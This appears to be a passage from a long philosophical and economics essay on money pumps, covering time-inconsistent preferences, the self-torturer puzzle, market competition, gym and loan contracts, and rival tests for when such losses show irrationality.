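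### Is a loss spread over three days a fault on any of them?

A time-slice theorist, who assesses a person's rationality one moment at a time, can accept everything in Dougherty's case except the conclusion that the patient is irrational. She may be rational on both Monday and Wednesday and still lose a minute. Dougherty replies by comparing her with someone who is liberal in youth and conservative in middle age. That person no longer endorses his earlier views, which may be why the change doesn't seem irrational. The patient, however, thinks each set of preferences is appropriate on its own day.

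Podgorski finds this sort of reply promising but asks what endorsing a preference means. It can't mean wanting to have the preference. On Monday, the patient most wants to take Help Early alone, so she should hope to wake up on Wednesday without her future bias. She would then count Tuesday's surgery again and refuse Help Late. Endorsing a preference also can't simply mean believing it is rational, because a person could have good evidence for that belief even if it were false.

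Podgorski also reports Richard Pettigrew's argument that exploitable preferences are irrational only if some other preferences would serve the person better from all of her perspectives and in every situation. The patient's preferences pass this test. Being neutral about the past would save her a minute here, but if the only offer had been Help Late on Wednesday, she would have refused a pill that she actually wants. However, the test seems too easy to pass, because the professor's cyclic preferences seem to pass it too. To replace them with a consistent ranking, he would have to reverse at least one of them, and he would then choose against his present wishes if he were offered only the two contracts that preference compares.

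### A thousand steps he cannot feel

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn 1990) describes a man whose preferences never change, so none of these replies helps him. He agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between any setting and the next. At the start of each week he may try out different settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He can then leave it there or turn it up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down.

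Each week, one more step seems to do him no harm and makes him $10,000 richer, so he takes it. But he can tell apart settings that are far enough from each other, and the current at setting 1,000 is very painful. By then he has $10,000,000, and White (2017) notes that he would be willing to return all of it to turn the device off.

The self-torturer therefore has cyclic preferences, like those of Gustafsson's coffee drinker, but with 1,001 options instead of three. He prefers option 1 to option 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. He has all these preferences in the first week and still has them in the last, more than nineteen years later. He may also care equally about every moment of his future. A slow sequence of bad trades therefore doesn't require a discount rate or a change of taste.

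The slow pace does affect what he gets along the way. After five years he is at about setting 260 and has received $2.6 million, and those may have been good years. So it isn't clear that his life as a whole has gone worse than if he had refused the device, just as it wasn't clear that the professor lost out by spending a year in each job. But he has reached a position he likes less than his starting point, and he has to live with it from then on.

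He also still has the $10,000,000, so this is not yet a money pump. To turn it into one, we would have to drop Quinn's rule against going back. If someone then offered to remove the device for $10,000,001, and he disliked the pain enough to pay, he would be back at 0 and a dollar poorer than when he started.

Foreseeing the offers may not stop him from turning the dial up. If they will continue for exactly 1,000 weeks whatever he does, he is in the same position as the professor with the persistent dean. Refusing one week's offer would only leave him one setting lower at the end, so he accepts every time.

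### Where should he stop?

Quinn accepts the man's preferences and thinks rationality should serve them. His solution is for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will want to take one more step when he gets there. The plan still binds him then if it was reasonable and correctly anticipated everything that would happen, including his later preferences.

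The self-torturer can find a stopping point by comparing only settings that feel clearly different. Suppose he considers every hundredth setting and likes 200 best. He then plans to stop at 200 and turn down the $10,000 for moving to 201, even though he couldn't feel the increase. The ticket holder prefers L when she resolves to keep it, but the self-torturer already prefers 201 to 200 when he makes his plan, so he never regards his stopping point as the best setting.

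The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou also accepts that the self-torturer's cyclic preferences can be rational, but she thinks he needs more than comparisons between pairs of settings. He also judges some settings good and others terrible, and on her view rationality forbids him to end up with something terrible when he could have had something good. This explains why he must not go all the way to 1,000, without requiring any particular step to be the first mistake.

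Duncan MacIntosh draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a man who really has these preferences should go to the maximum, because wherever he stopped, he would prefer another setting. But the fact that every setting loses some comparison does not make them equally bad. Setting 200 may lose only to the settings slightly above it, while 1,000 loses to hundreds of others.

One could also deny that a well-informed person would have these preferences. If every two neighbouring settings felt the same, 0 would feel the same as 1, 1 the same as 2, and so on, so 0 would feel the same as 1,000. Since it doesn't, some steps must change how he feels, even if he can't detect the change by comparing neighbours. If the comfort he loses between 0 and 1,000 is worth more to him than $10,000,000, and the losses from the steps add up, then the average step takes away comfort worth more to him than the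 $10,000 he gets for it.

He might discover some of these differences during his weekly trials. Suppose 40 is the lowest setting that he can distinguish from 0. He can't tell 39 from 40 directly, but he can tell that only 40 feels different from 0. Quinn could answer that there is no exact lowest setting, because the man's judgements around 40 would vary between trials. But if he noticed a difference from 0 more often at 40 than at 39, he would still have evidence that the two settings differ.

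On this diagnosis, he makes his weekly choices by a short cut: when two pains seem alike, he ignores the difference and decides by the money. This works well for a single choice, but over a thousand choices the differences he ignores add up to severe pain. Once he sees this, he has reason to revise his preferences between neighbouring settings. At some point he would then refuse $10,000 for a step he can't feel, as Quinn recommends, but because he thought the step was a bad bargain, not because he had planned to stop there.

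## Do people lose money this way in real markets?

The ticket holder and the professor each dealt with a single trader who could set his own terms, but most people can go to another trader. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) describes two ways economists have used money pumps to rule out unusual preferences. Some argue that people with such preferences would trade themselves into bankruptcy and so play little part in the economy. Others argue that the preferences must be rare because we seldom see anyone do this. Both arguments assume that if a trader could pump someone, one eventually would.

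In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) show that competition between traders can prevent such losses. In their model, people trade claims to consumption on different dates. Their preferences may change from one date to the next, and they may be completely wrong about what they will do later. Even so, under certain conditions, nobody makes a series of trades that leaves her with less than she started with.

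### One trader or many

Laibson's slides give an example with three days, which we can put in dollars. A woman has $300 to spend on day 1, $200 on day 2 and $100 on day 3. She measures the benefit of a day's spending by its logarithm, so a 10% increase matters as much to her on a poor day as on a rich one. On any day, she gives each later day half the weight of the present one. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are her spending on the three days, she wants to maximise

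ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃) on day 1, and ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ on day 2.

She is naive, so on day 1 she expects to keep to her plans. Because she gives days 2 and 3 equal weight, she would like to spend the same amount on each. A trader with no rivals offers her $291, $146 and $146 for the three days in exchange for what she has. This is about $17 less in total, but she values it just as highly, so she accepts once the trader adds a tiny extra payment. On day 2, she gives that day twice the weight of day 3, and the trader offers her $184 and $92 in exchange for the two sums of $146. She accepts again and ends up with less for each of the three days than she had at the start, about $33 less in total.

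If many traders compete to exchange a dollar on one day for a dollar on another, she still changes her mind, but it costs her nothing:

| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $300, $200, $100 | $300, $200, $100 |
| After trading on day 1 | $291, $146, $146 | $300, $150, $150 |
| After trading on day 2 | $291, $184, $92 | $300, $200, $100 |

When prices are fixed, every trade swaps things of equal market value, so a trader who throws nothing away ends up with holdings worth as much as those she started with. No series of trades at those prices can leave her with payments that are smaller than her original ones on at least one date and larger on none, because those payments would be worth less.

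Competition would also make the trader who sold tickets lose money. Suppose anyone can borrow or lend at 10% a year. In year 0, the market price of L is $62.09 and that of S is $40.98, so the trader loses about $20 when he gives her L for S and $1. He can recover it only if nobody else makes her a fair offer for L during the next four years. But in year 4, other traders would pay her about $90.91 for L, which pays $100 a year later, so she would have no reason to exchange it for S, which pays $60.

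### When competition is not enough

According to Selden and Wei's *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (2015), the theorem requires people to know the prices for every date in advance, and those prices must not change. It also requires their preferences to be separable over time, unlike those of Schwarz's wine drinker, whose wish for a glass depended on what she drank the day before.

Laibson and Yariv give a counterexample with non-separable preferences, and Selden and Wei adapt it. On day 1, a woman cares only about her spending on day 3. On day 2, she wants to maximise ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is ½, we measure spending in hundreds of dollars, and a dollar on one day always buys a dollar on another. If she reaches day 2 with $50, she saves it all for day 3. But each extra dollar, up to a total of $100, makes her spend $2 more on day 2 and leave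 $1 less for day 3. With $80, she would spend $60 and leave only $20.

Suppose she is owed $80 on day 3 and foresees all this. Her best option on day 1 is to give away $30, leaving her with $50 on day 3. That result is dominated, even though nobody charged her an unfair price. She gives up the $30 to control what she does later, much as the holder of ticket L paid $3 for a lock. With the usual separable preferences, a richer person spends more on every day, so giving money away would not help.

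Trading costs can also cause a loss. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, found that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people have mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. Suppose the woman with $300, $200 and $100 has to pay a 1% commission. On day 1 she moves $50 from day 2 to day 3, and on day 2 she moves it back. She pays 50 cents each time, so she ends up with her original amounts less $1, although no one set out to exploit her. If she were sophisticated, she would foresee that she would end up with the same amounts, and would not trade.

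Even when no pump is possible, a person may be worse off for being able to trade. In another of Laibson's examples, a sophisticated woman with the same preferences starts with $250, $200 and $150 to spend on days 1, 2 and 3. She knows that if she leaves this alone, on day 2 she will move money from day 3 to day 2, and spend about $233 and $117 on those days. So on day 1 she moves some of day 3's money to day 1 herself, and ends up with $300, $200 and $100. This is worse than what she started with by her day 1 standards, and also by her day 2 and day 3 standards, because she has $50 less on day 3. She would have done better by her standards on every day if she could have bound herself not to trade. But this is not a money pump, because she spent $50 more on day 1.

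### Paying for a gym and not going

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) compared how often 7,752 members of three New England health clubs went to the gym with the contracts they had chosen. Two of the clubs charged between $70 and $85 a month for a contract that renewed automatically until the member cancelled. A yearly contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired automatically. A ten-visit pass cost $100.

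The 866 monthly members without employer subsidies went an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months. They paid an average of $17.27 a visit, and 80 per cent of them would have saved money by paying $10 a visit instead. Over a whole membership, they lost an average of $614 of the $1,423 they paid.

A monthly contract makes sense for someone who goes often enough. In a small survey at a Californian mall, gym users expected to go 9.5 times in the next month, and at that rate an $80 fee comes to $8.42 a visit. Actual attendance at the three clubs averaged 4.17 visits a month. The people surveyed were not the members in the attendance records, so the survey does not prove that those members overestimated their attendance. But when DellaVigna and Malmendier told the respondents to assume five visits a month, 30 out of 48 preferred the ten-visit pass to a $70 monthly contract.

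The contract may not be a money pump, even though a member would have more money left if she made the same number of visits with the pass. The price per visit affects how often people go. A sophisticated member might choose a flat fee because each visit is then free, which makes it easier to get herself to the gym. If the fee gets her to go even once or twice more a month, she gets something for the extra money.

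That does not explain what happened when members stopped going. On average, monthly members paid $187 for the 2.31 full months between their last visit and the end of their contract. To cancel, they had to write a letter or visit the club, and DellaVigna and Malmendier value the time this took at less than $15. They calculate that a time-consistent person who expected never to return would wait only a few days for a convenient moment to cancel.

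These last payments are the part of the gym example most like a slow money pump, because each month the member pays for nothing. She may have put off cancelling each month because she expected to do it the next. But she may also have forgotten about the contract, in which case the payments aren't evidence of her preferences. The club also keeps charging until she acts, whereas a trader needs the professor's agreement to each new exchange. Most of the $614 probably results from an ordinary mistake about how often she would go or how soon she would cancel.

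### A loan that looks cheaper than it is

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, ask what kind of loan competing lenders would offer to someone who underestimates her impatience. She borrows on one date and repays on two later dates. When she signs, she cares equally about both repayments. When the first falls due, she gives the second only β times the weight of the first, which is less than she had expected.

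For example, suppose that repaying x thousand dollars on one date is a burden of x²/2, so that one large payment hurts more than the same amount split over two dates. The interest rate is zero and β is ½. A sophisticated woman borrows $2,000 and commits to repaying $1,000 on each of two dates. By her standards when she signs, she gains 2 − ½ − ½ = 1.

A naive woman gets a different contract. It gives her $3,000 now and offers two ways to repay:

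| Repayment | First date | Second date | Burden when she signs | Burden on the first date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The option she expects to use | $1,732 | $0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The option she actually uses | $1,000 | $2,000 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

She accepts because she expects to use the cheaper option and gain 1.5. But on the first date the two options seem equally burdensome to her, so the lender needs only a tiny concession to make her choose the other one. She ends up gaining 0.5, half of what the sophisticated woman gains. If β were below about 0.41, she would have done better not to borrow.

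Her mistake can be very small. If she had expected to give the second repayment a weight of 0.51, she would still have been sure she would use the cheaper option and would have signed the same contract. Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that any overestimate of her self-control, however slight, causes a sudden drop in her welfare.

Competition doesn't remove this loss. In the example, the lender lends $3,000 and gets $3,000 back, so he only breaks even. He can't offer her the sophisticated woman's loan, because a rival would attract her with more money up front and a tempting way to delay repayment. Laibson and Yariv's traders exchange money at one price open to everyone, but this borrower has an exclusive contract with a large fee for paying late. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that in their three-date model, she would never repay more than she expected if she could refinance on the first date without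 a penalty.

They compare these contracts to credit cards that charge no interest if the holder pays the whole balance within a month, but charge it on every purchase if she leaves even $1 unpaid. They propose banning large penalties for postponing small amounts. A borrower who is only slightly naive will predict her repayments fairly well if she can postpone any amount at a single interest rate. She then borrows less and is better off, while a sophisticated borrower does as well as before.

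The naive borrower's loan is not a money pump, because she repays exactly what she borrowed and has the money early. All her trouble comes from forecasting poorly and having to repay on an inconvenient schedule. A borrower who takes out a payday loan with high fees does end up with less money, but she also gets an advance.

Firms can also profit from customers who overlook a fee altogether. In a model that Laibson describes, a bank offers a cheap account and makes money from extra charges that some customers don't expect. Suppose an account costs the bank $100 a year to run, half its customers pay $150 in unexpected charges, and the rest avoid them with an effort worth $20. The bank breaks even if it charges everyone $25. The unwary then pay $175, and the wary bear a total cost of $45, including their effort. A rival that charges a flat $100 gains nothing by explaining this to the unwary,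 because once they understood it, they would do better to stay with the bank and avoid the charges.

In that example, competition returns the bank's extra income to its customers through the low basic price, although wary customers get some of what the unwary pay. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, argue that competition often returns less. A bank that paid people to open accounts would attract some who only wanted the payment and would avoid every charge. This limits how much banks can offer new customers, so competing banks may all keep some of the profit from hidden charges. The customers who pay those charges have misjudged a price, which people with perfectly consistent preferences can also do.

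### What supermarket receipts reveal

In *The Money Pump Index as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), Echenique, Lee and Shum looked for inconsistency in ordinary shopping. They assumed that a household prefers the basket of goods it buys to any other it could have afforded. Its purchases over many weeks may then imply a cycle of preferences.

Suppose coffee costs $3 a packet and tea $2, and a household buys four packets of coffee and one of tea for $14. The next month coffee costs $2 and tea $3, and the household buys one packet of coffee and four of tea, again for $14. In each month, the other month's basket would have cost only $11. The household therefore appears to prefer each basket to the other.

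A trader who bought the tea basket in the first month and the coffee basket in the second would have spent $22 on goods for which the household paid $28. The money pump index is his gain as a share of the household's spending, which here is 6/28, or about 21%. For a cycle of n baskets, where the household bought basket xᵢ at prices pᵢ, the formula is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ].

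Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of supermarket records for 494 American households, grouped into four-week periods. About four-fifths of the households had at least one cycle, but the index averaged only around 6% of spending. They concluded that inconsistencies were common but mostly small. After allowing for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational.

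In a 2013 comment on the method, Smeulders, Cherchye, Spieksma and De Rock proved that the average of the index over all of a household's cycles is hard to compute in general, meaning that no known method is fast for every set of data. Computing the average requires finding every cycle, and there are more than 10²⁵ possible cycles among 26 periods. Echenique and colleagues had used only short cycles. Smeulders and colleagues suggested reporting a household's most costly and least costly cycles instead, because a computer can find both quickly.

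A harder problem is that the household in the example may have had a reason to pay more. It could have bought the same five packets of coffee and five of tea for $22, but with most of the tea in the first month and most of the coffee in the second. If it had coffee-drinking guests in the first month, it paid $6 to have the coffee when it wanted it. It might also have stocked up during an earlier sale. Researchers who use the index rule out such explanations by assuming that the household ranked baskets in the same way throughout the two years.

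Researchers could test that assumption by comparing cycles across two neighbouring months with cycles across two months a year apart. If tastes drift, choices made a year apart should conflict more often. If a household has stable but cyclic preferences, like the coffee drinker with her lumps of sugar, the gap should make little difference. The 6% is money that an imaginary trader might have made. The households did not buy and sell the same goods in a circle, so the index does not show that anyone pumped them.

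### Asking the same question twice

Experiments in which people choose between the same two payments on two different occasions give more direct evidence of reversals. In *Four days later in Cincinnati* and in Halevy's experiment, people changed their choices, though often not in the way hyperbolic discounting predicts.

In Halevy's data, the students' first-week answers could have helped a trader predict who would change their answers later. That week, 51 of the 117 students asked for different compensation for waiting a week now than for waiting a week later. Of these, 36 (71%) later changed their answers, compared with 25 of the other 66 (38%). But the first-week answers were a poor guide to the direction of the change, since most of the 12 students who fitted the hyperbolic account in other respects leaned towards the later payment.

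A trader could still make money without knowing which way people will switch. He could let them exchange one payment for the other whenever they liked and charge a small fee each time, as a stockbroker does. Anyone who switched and then switched back would pay two fees and end up with the payment she started with. But if people are as likely to switch one way as the other, we can conclude from their losses only that they changed their minds, perhaps for good reasons. The ticket holder is different because she can predict from her discount function which way she will switch, and when.

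Choices between sooner and later sums of money may also be a poor measure of patience. Dean and Sautmann point out that researchers can infer a person's discount factor from these choices only if she ignores her outside circumstances when she answers. If she can borrow cheaply in the first week but not in the fourth, she may start to prefer the sooner payment without having become less patient.

In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) avoided this problem by asking people to divide tedious tasks between two dates. When the first date came, participants tended to put off more of the work than they had originally chosen to. Many of them wanted to bind themselves to their earlier choice, but few would pay to do so. A companion experiment with money found very little inconsistency.

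Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka cite a similar result for food. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), hungry people tended to prefer less healthy snacks than people who had eaten, and they underestimated how much their own preferences would change once they were full. A seller could take advantage of that, but the change comes from hunger and can happen in an hour.

### Why clear pumps are hard to find

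A seller who understands a customer's weakness has little reason to use a money pump. The ticket trader needed four years and two sales to make $2 from the naive ticket holder, and in that time she might have noticed what he was doing or found a better offer. The health clubs collected hundreds of dollars from the average monthly member with one contract. Overpriced subscriptions and contracts with late-payment penalties also give the customer something, so they are easier to sell than a series of trades that leaves her with what she already had.

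Pumps are also hard to detect, because a shop's records don't show what its customers own, what they have sold elsewhere or what they wanted at the time. To identify even the simple ticket pump, a researcher would have to know that the woman held S before year 0, that she learned nothing in the next four years, and that she had no use for L in the meantime.

Employers and other institutions may prevent some losses before a trader can cause them. *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium* (2018) points out that many private institutions restrict people's choices in ways that help them with self-control. Firms make employees join health and retirement schemes, and seldom let them choose how much to produce and be paid in proportion. But firms don't advertise these restrictions as a benefit, which is puzzling if people know they need them. One possible explanation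 is that naive people would see no reason to pay for such help, though they may still benefit from it.

The rarity of obvious pumps is therefore poor evidence that people have consistent preferences. Laibson and Yariv draw the same conclusion from their theorem, which implies that people in a competitive market would avoid Dutch books whether or not their preferences are consistent. The two groups would still respond differently to price changes, so economists can look for inconsistency in those responses rather than in bankruptcies.

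## When does a money pump show that someone is irrational?

Someone who trades her way back to where she started and ends up a few dollars poorer doesn't necessarily have irrational preferences, since she might have been badly informed or had good reason to change her mind. Theorists have proposed several tests for whether such a loss shows irrationality. None sets a time limit, but they give different results for slow losses because they require different things to stay the same between trades.

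### What has fallen due by the end

Armstrong's strong pumps return both parties to their starting position before anything has paid out, so the trader can begin again at once. His weak pumps only leave the person where she would have been without trading, minus the fee. Armstrong links each kind of pump to an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

A strong pump is possible exactly when someone's preferences violate transitivity. Transitivity requires that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she also likes A at least as much as C. If she would accept a series of trades that returns her to her starting point, and she positively wants at least one of them, her preferences violate transitivity. Conversely, if her preferences violate transitivity, a trader can find such a series. Armstrong assumes here that she can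 compare any two options, and that she reverses a preference only when conditions have objectively changed.

If someone's preferences are transitive, a weak pump is possible exactly when they violate independence. This axiom requires that a preference between two prizes stay the same when each becomes one possible prize in otherwise identical lotteries. Suppose a woman has a raffle ticket with a 25% chance of being drawn in June, when it would pay $3,000. In January a trader offers her a ticket with the same chance of being drawn, which would then give her an 80% chance of $4,000. She prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, so she pays $1 to swap. But she also prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, so if her number is drawn in June, she pays another $1 to swap back. She then wins the same $3,000 she would have won without trading, but is $2 poorer. If her number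 isn't drawn, she wins nothing, as she would have without trading, and is $1 poorer.

The trader cannot repeat this immediately, because the raffle is over. He also needs the draw to happen between his two offers, but it doesn't matter whether that takes five months or five seconds.

Armstrong concedes that a person who violates independence could look ahead and protect herself. Gustafsson describes a pump that works on her even if she does. In the raffle, the woman starts with the ticket for the 80% chance. The trader asks for $1 to go away. If she refuses and her number comes up, he will offer to swap the 80% chance for a certain $3,000, and she knows that she will accept. Refusing would therefore leave her with a 25% chance of $3,000, which she likes less than her current ticket. So she pays $1 to keep a ticket that she could have kept for nothing by refusing both offers.

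### Paying for what she could have kept

Gustafsson's own test is that a rational person never knowingly pays for what she could have kept for free. It compares what she ends up with to what she would have had if she had refused every offer.

Missing the best available result is not enough to show that someone is irrational. Suppose the professor starts with contract A and ends up with contract C minus a fee, when he could have had C without the fee. He still prefers C minus the fee to A, and the dean had to give him something in return for his money.

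For a money pump to show that someone is irrational, her preferences must also force the loss on her. *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2013) describes someone who cannot rank a scuba trip against a safari, even when one of them comes with an extra $50. One box contains a scuba ticket and another contains a safari ticket. She puts $50 into one box and later chooses a box to keep. If she puts the money with the scuba ticket and then takes the safari, she loses $50 that she could have kept by putting it with the safari ticket. But she can always choose the box with the money without acting against any preference. This is true however long she waits between the two steps, as long as she remembers which box has the money.

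A time limit doesn't seem to apply when the dean asks for his bribe first, because the professor pays only once and there is no gap between trades to measure. His reasoning would have been the same whether the offers he pays to avoid were due that afternoon or over the next two years.

### A trader who knows no more than she does

Gustafsson does not let the trader in a money pump rely on anything that the agent doesn't know, because someone can lose money through ignorance alone. Suppose a man sells his umbrella for $5 on a sunny morning to a neighbour who has seen the weather forecast. When the rain starts, just as the man is about to go out, he buys it back for $15. He didn't need the umbrella in between, and he is $10 poorer, but there is nothing wrong with his preferences. He would have kept the umbrella if he had seen the forecast too.

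He also mentions the philosopher Rachael Briggs's suggestion that what matters is whether the trader behaves as the agent expects, not how much he knows. The trader could be a machine that makes one offer in year 0 and another in year 4, with both offers printed on the front. The ticket holder with one ticket of each kind would still put in her two dollars, even if the machine's builders knew nothing about her discount function. This weakens Callender's complaint that a trader can profit only if he knows when her preferences will reverse and what she will pay. A trader would need that knowledge to seek out such customers, but not to make the offers.

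When the trades are spread over a long period, the agent has to know her own future preferences as well as the offers. The professor can easily predict his preferences because they never change, but the ticket holder has to foresee that hers will reverse. A naive ticket holder therefore fails the condition even if she has read both offers on the machine.

### Worse at every moment

When someone's preferences change, a critic seems to have to choose which preferences to judge her by. One way to avoid this choice is to count a loss against her only if it is a loss by the preferences she has at every moment. Hedden calls a series of actions tragic if the person prefers, at all times, some other series she could have performed.

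The holder of one S and one L performs a tragic series. In both year 0 and year 4, she would rather make neither swap than both. The critic can accept either year's preferences and still conclude that she has done badly. The ten-year borrower is different, because she preferred the loan to no loan when she took it out. If she regrets it in the fifth year, she has done badly only by her fifth-year preferences.

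The test has to concern the times when the person is choosing, or at least when the loss is still to come, rather than literally "every moment." On both Monday and Wednesday, the patient who takes both of Dougherty's pills prefers taking neither to taking both. But by Friday the extra minute of pain is over, and because she is future-biased, she no longer minds it.

Even with that restriction, people whose preferences seem reasonable can fail the test. Hedden adapts Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at twenty and knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes whether or not he signed. At each age he wants to make the donation open to him then, whatever he does at the other age. But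 at both ages he would rather make neither donation than both, since the two cancel out and he loses the whole inheritance. His loss has the same structure as the ticket holder's, and it takes forty years. Few people would say it shows that his politics are irrational at either age.

A very quick loss can be just as misleading. In a puzzle by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that Hedden retells, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to someone at shorter and shorter intervals, so that she makes all her choices within a minute. She goes to heaven if she eats finitely many slices and to hell if she eats infinitely many. No single slice changes whether the total is finite or infinite, so she has a reason to eat each one, and she ends up in hell. This happens even though there is nothing odd about wanting heaven first and apple second, and even though she would have preferred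 at every moment to eat none.

Hedden concludes that a tragic series is not in itself a sign of irrational preferences. On his view, a person's options are the decisions she can make now, so it makes no sense to say that she ought to have performed a whole series of actions over years. In year 0, the ticket holder can decide about the first swap but not what she will do about the second.

Gustafsson's reply applies only to people like the professor. Two people can land in a prisoner's dilemma because they want different things, but the professor wants the same things every spring. If his earlier and later selves agree about everything and each knows what the others have done, they should have no trouble coordinating, so he can blame only the structure of his preferences when he loses money. The nobleman and the ticket holder, by contrast, can say that their earlier and later selves disagree.

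The ticket holder differs from the nobleman in the reason for the disagreement. The nobleman will have come to see politics differently, perhaps after forty years of argument and experience, whereas the ticket holder will have seen nothing new and will change her mind only because the payments are closer. So the every-moment test is most useful for ruling out cases like the loan. If a loss passes the test, the critic still has to show that the person had no good reason to change her mind before calling her irrational.

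### The loss as a symptom

David Lewis took another approach. He thought that the contradictory opinions behind a Dutch book are irrational whether or not anyone loses money because of them. As he pointed out, "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and anyone who sees one coming can refuse to deal with him. Many philosophers read Frank Ramsey's original remark about betting in the same way. Levy expresses the corresponding idea about cyclic preferences when he calls vulnerability to the dean "indicative, not constitutive" of the fault, though he doubts that anyone has shown what the fault is.

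An attitude can leave someone worse off without being irrational. Hedden cites psychological work suggesting that people with an inflated sense of their own talents tend to be happier and more successful. An accurate view of one's talents may therefore be a disadvantage, but nobody would call it irrational.

The professor's preferences contain roughly the kind of contradiction that Lewis describes. He thinks exchanging A for C is an improvement when he compares them directly, but when he considers going from A to C by way of B, he thinks each step makes him worse off. He can reach both conclusions in the same minute, without meeting the dean.

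The ticket holder also judges the same exchange in opposite ways, but only on different dates. In year 0 she can predict that she will later be glad to give up L for S, but she doesn't have to agree with that later judgment.

To extend Lewis's diagnosis to the ticket holder, we need a requirement that links her preferences on different dates. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls such a requirement irreducibly diachronic if a person can break it without breaking any requirement about a single time. If time-slice theorists are right that rationality includes no irreducibly diachronic requirements, her loss is not a symptom of irrationality, however quickly or slowly the trader brings it about.

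### Traders she will never meet

MacIver (2016), in *Against Dutch Book Arguments*, objects that the mere possibility of a pump proves very little. To make sure her preferences contain no cycles, a person would have to compare everything with everything else, which takes an enormous amount of thought. This would protect her from hostile traders, but they are rare, since most people we deal with are neutral or want to cooperate. MacIver likens the money pump argument against cyclic preferences to arguing that nobody should ever go outside because someone might attack them.

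This would be a powerful reply to anyone who recommended consistent preferences as a way of saving money, but Gustafsson doesn't recommend them for that reason. He assumes that if certain preferences would force a person to do something irrational in one possible situation, then it is irrational to have them in any situation. Suppose two professors have the same cyclic preferences, but only one works for a corrupt dean. It would be strange to call only that professor irrational, since the other has merely been lucky in his employer. Even if both are irrational, it doesn't follow that the lucky professor should spend time looking for cycles in his preferences, so MacIver may still be right about which faults are worth correcting.

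MacIver also argues that people remember earlier trades, so someone with cyclic preferences can have a rule that she stops trading as soon as she notices that she is going in a circle. Gustafsson thinks that such a rule makes no sense by her own standards. When the professor has contract B and the dean offers him A for $20, he prefers A minus $20 to B. If he refuses only because he once had A for nothing, he is basing his choice on a lost opportunity that he can't get back by refusing. One could answer that he has learned from the circle to distrust his preferences and that refusing is a sensible precaution, but then he has begun to give those preferences up. The rule also doesn't protect him when the dean asks for the bribe first, because there are no earlier trades to remember.

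MacIver also distinguishes choosing between two things one doesn't have from giving up one thing for another. People are often reluctant to exchange what they have, and MacIver thinks this is reasonable, because they know how it works and have learned to live with it. Someone might therefore have cyclic preferences among three jobs when she is looking for work, yet refuse to leave whichever one she takes. If the dean makes his offers slowly, this attachment has time to grow. After a year as an associate professor, Mr. S. may no longer want to move. He would then escape the pump, but only because he no longer had the preferences about exchanges that it depends on.

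The philosopher Nick Beckstead asked in his dissertation why we never hear about people who get money pumped. He considered whether nobody offers them the right trades, but thought it more likely that they don't act on their preferences rigidly. When they see a money pump coming, they change their preferences or stop acting on some of them. He concluded that money pumps pose no practical danger to people. Money pumps may still reveal an imperfection, but it doesn't follow that people could adopt a better way of choosing.

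Gustafsson accepts much the same facts. He cites a finding by Arkes and colleagues that people do not let themselves be pumped repeatedly. This doesn't trouble him, because he counts revising one's preferences as a success for the argument. He would be more worried if otherwise rational people kept their cyclic preferences and went on paying. He also discusses Etchart's suggestion that most people, being inconsistent themselves, would not do to others what they wouldn't like done to them. He answers that some traders are consistent, and some don't live by the golden rule.

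### Six cases compared

The table applies the tests to earlier money-pump cases. The professor faces the persistent dean, and the ticket holder has one S and one L. Everyone knows the offers and their own later preferences, so the trader never has better information than they do.

| Case | Armstrong's kind of pump | Pays for what could have been kept free | Worse at every moment | Preferences conflict at one time |
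|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid cyclic trade | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ten-year loan | Neither | No | No | No |
| Ticket pump | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Paid lock | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Pain pump | Weak | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Self-torturer | Neither | No | Disputed | Yes |

The speed of the trades doesn't affect any of the columns. If the dean makes his offers over three years, for a job that begins after the last offer, the professor's entries stay the same as long as his preferences do. The ticket pump's entries are the same whether the trader waits four years or a week. The pain pump needs a delay, but only until Tuesday's surgery is over. If the lender collected all his repayments within a month, the borrower would still have had the use of the money first.

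The ticket pump literally meets Armstrong's definition of a strong pump, since the woman ends up with the same two tickets and neither has paid out. Yet the trader cannot repeat it, and her preferences are transitive every day, even though transitive preferences are supposed to make strong pumps impossible. The explanation is that Armstrong assumes people reverse a preference only when conditions have objectively changed. If the approach of a payment counts as such a change, she has not returned to the same situation, and the pump is not strong. If it doesn't count, she is inconsistent in a way that Armstrong sets aside before he states his result.

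It is also unclear whether she fails Gustafsson's test. She knowingly pays $2 for tickets that she could have kept for nothing, which he calls irrational. But preferences stay constant in all his examples, and his reply to Hedden depends on their doing so. To use his test against her, we have to add that her preference should not have changed merely because the payments came closer.

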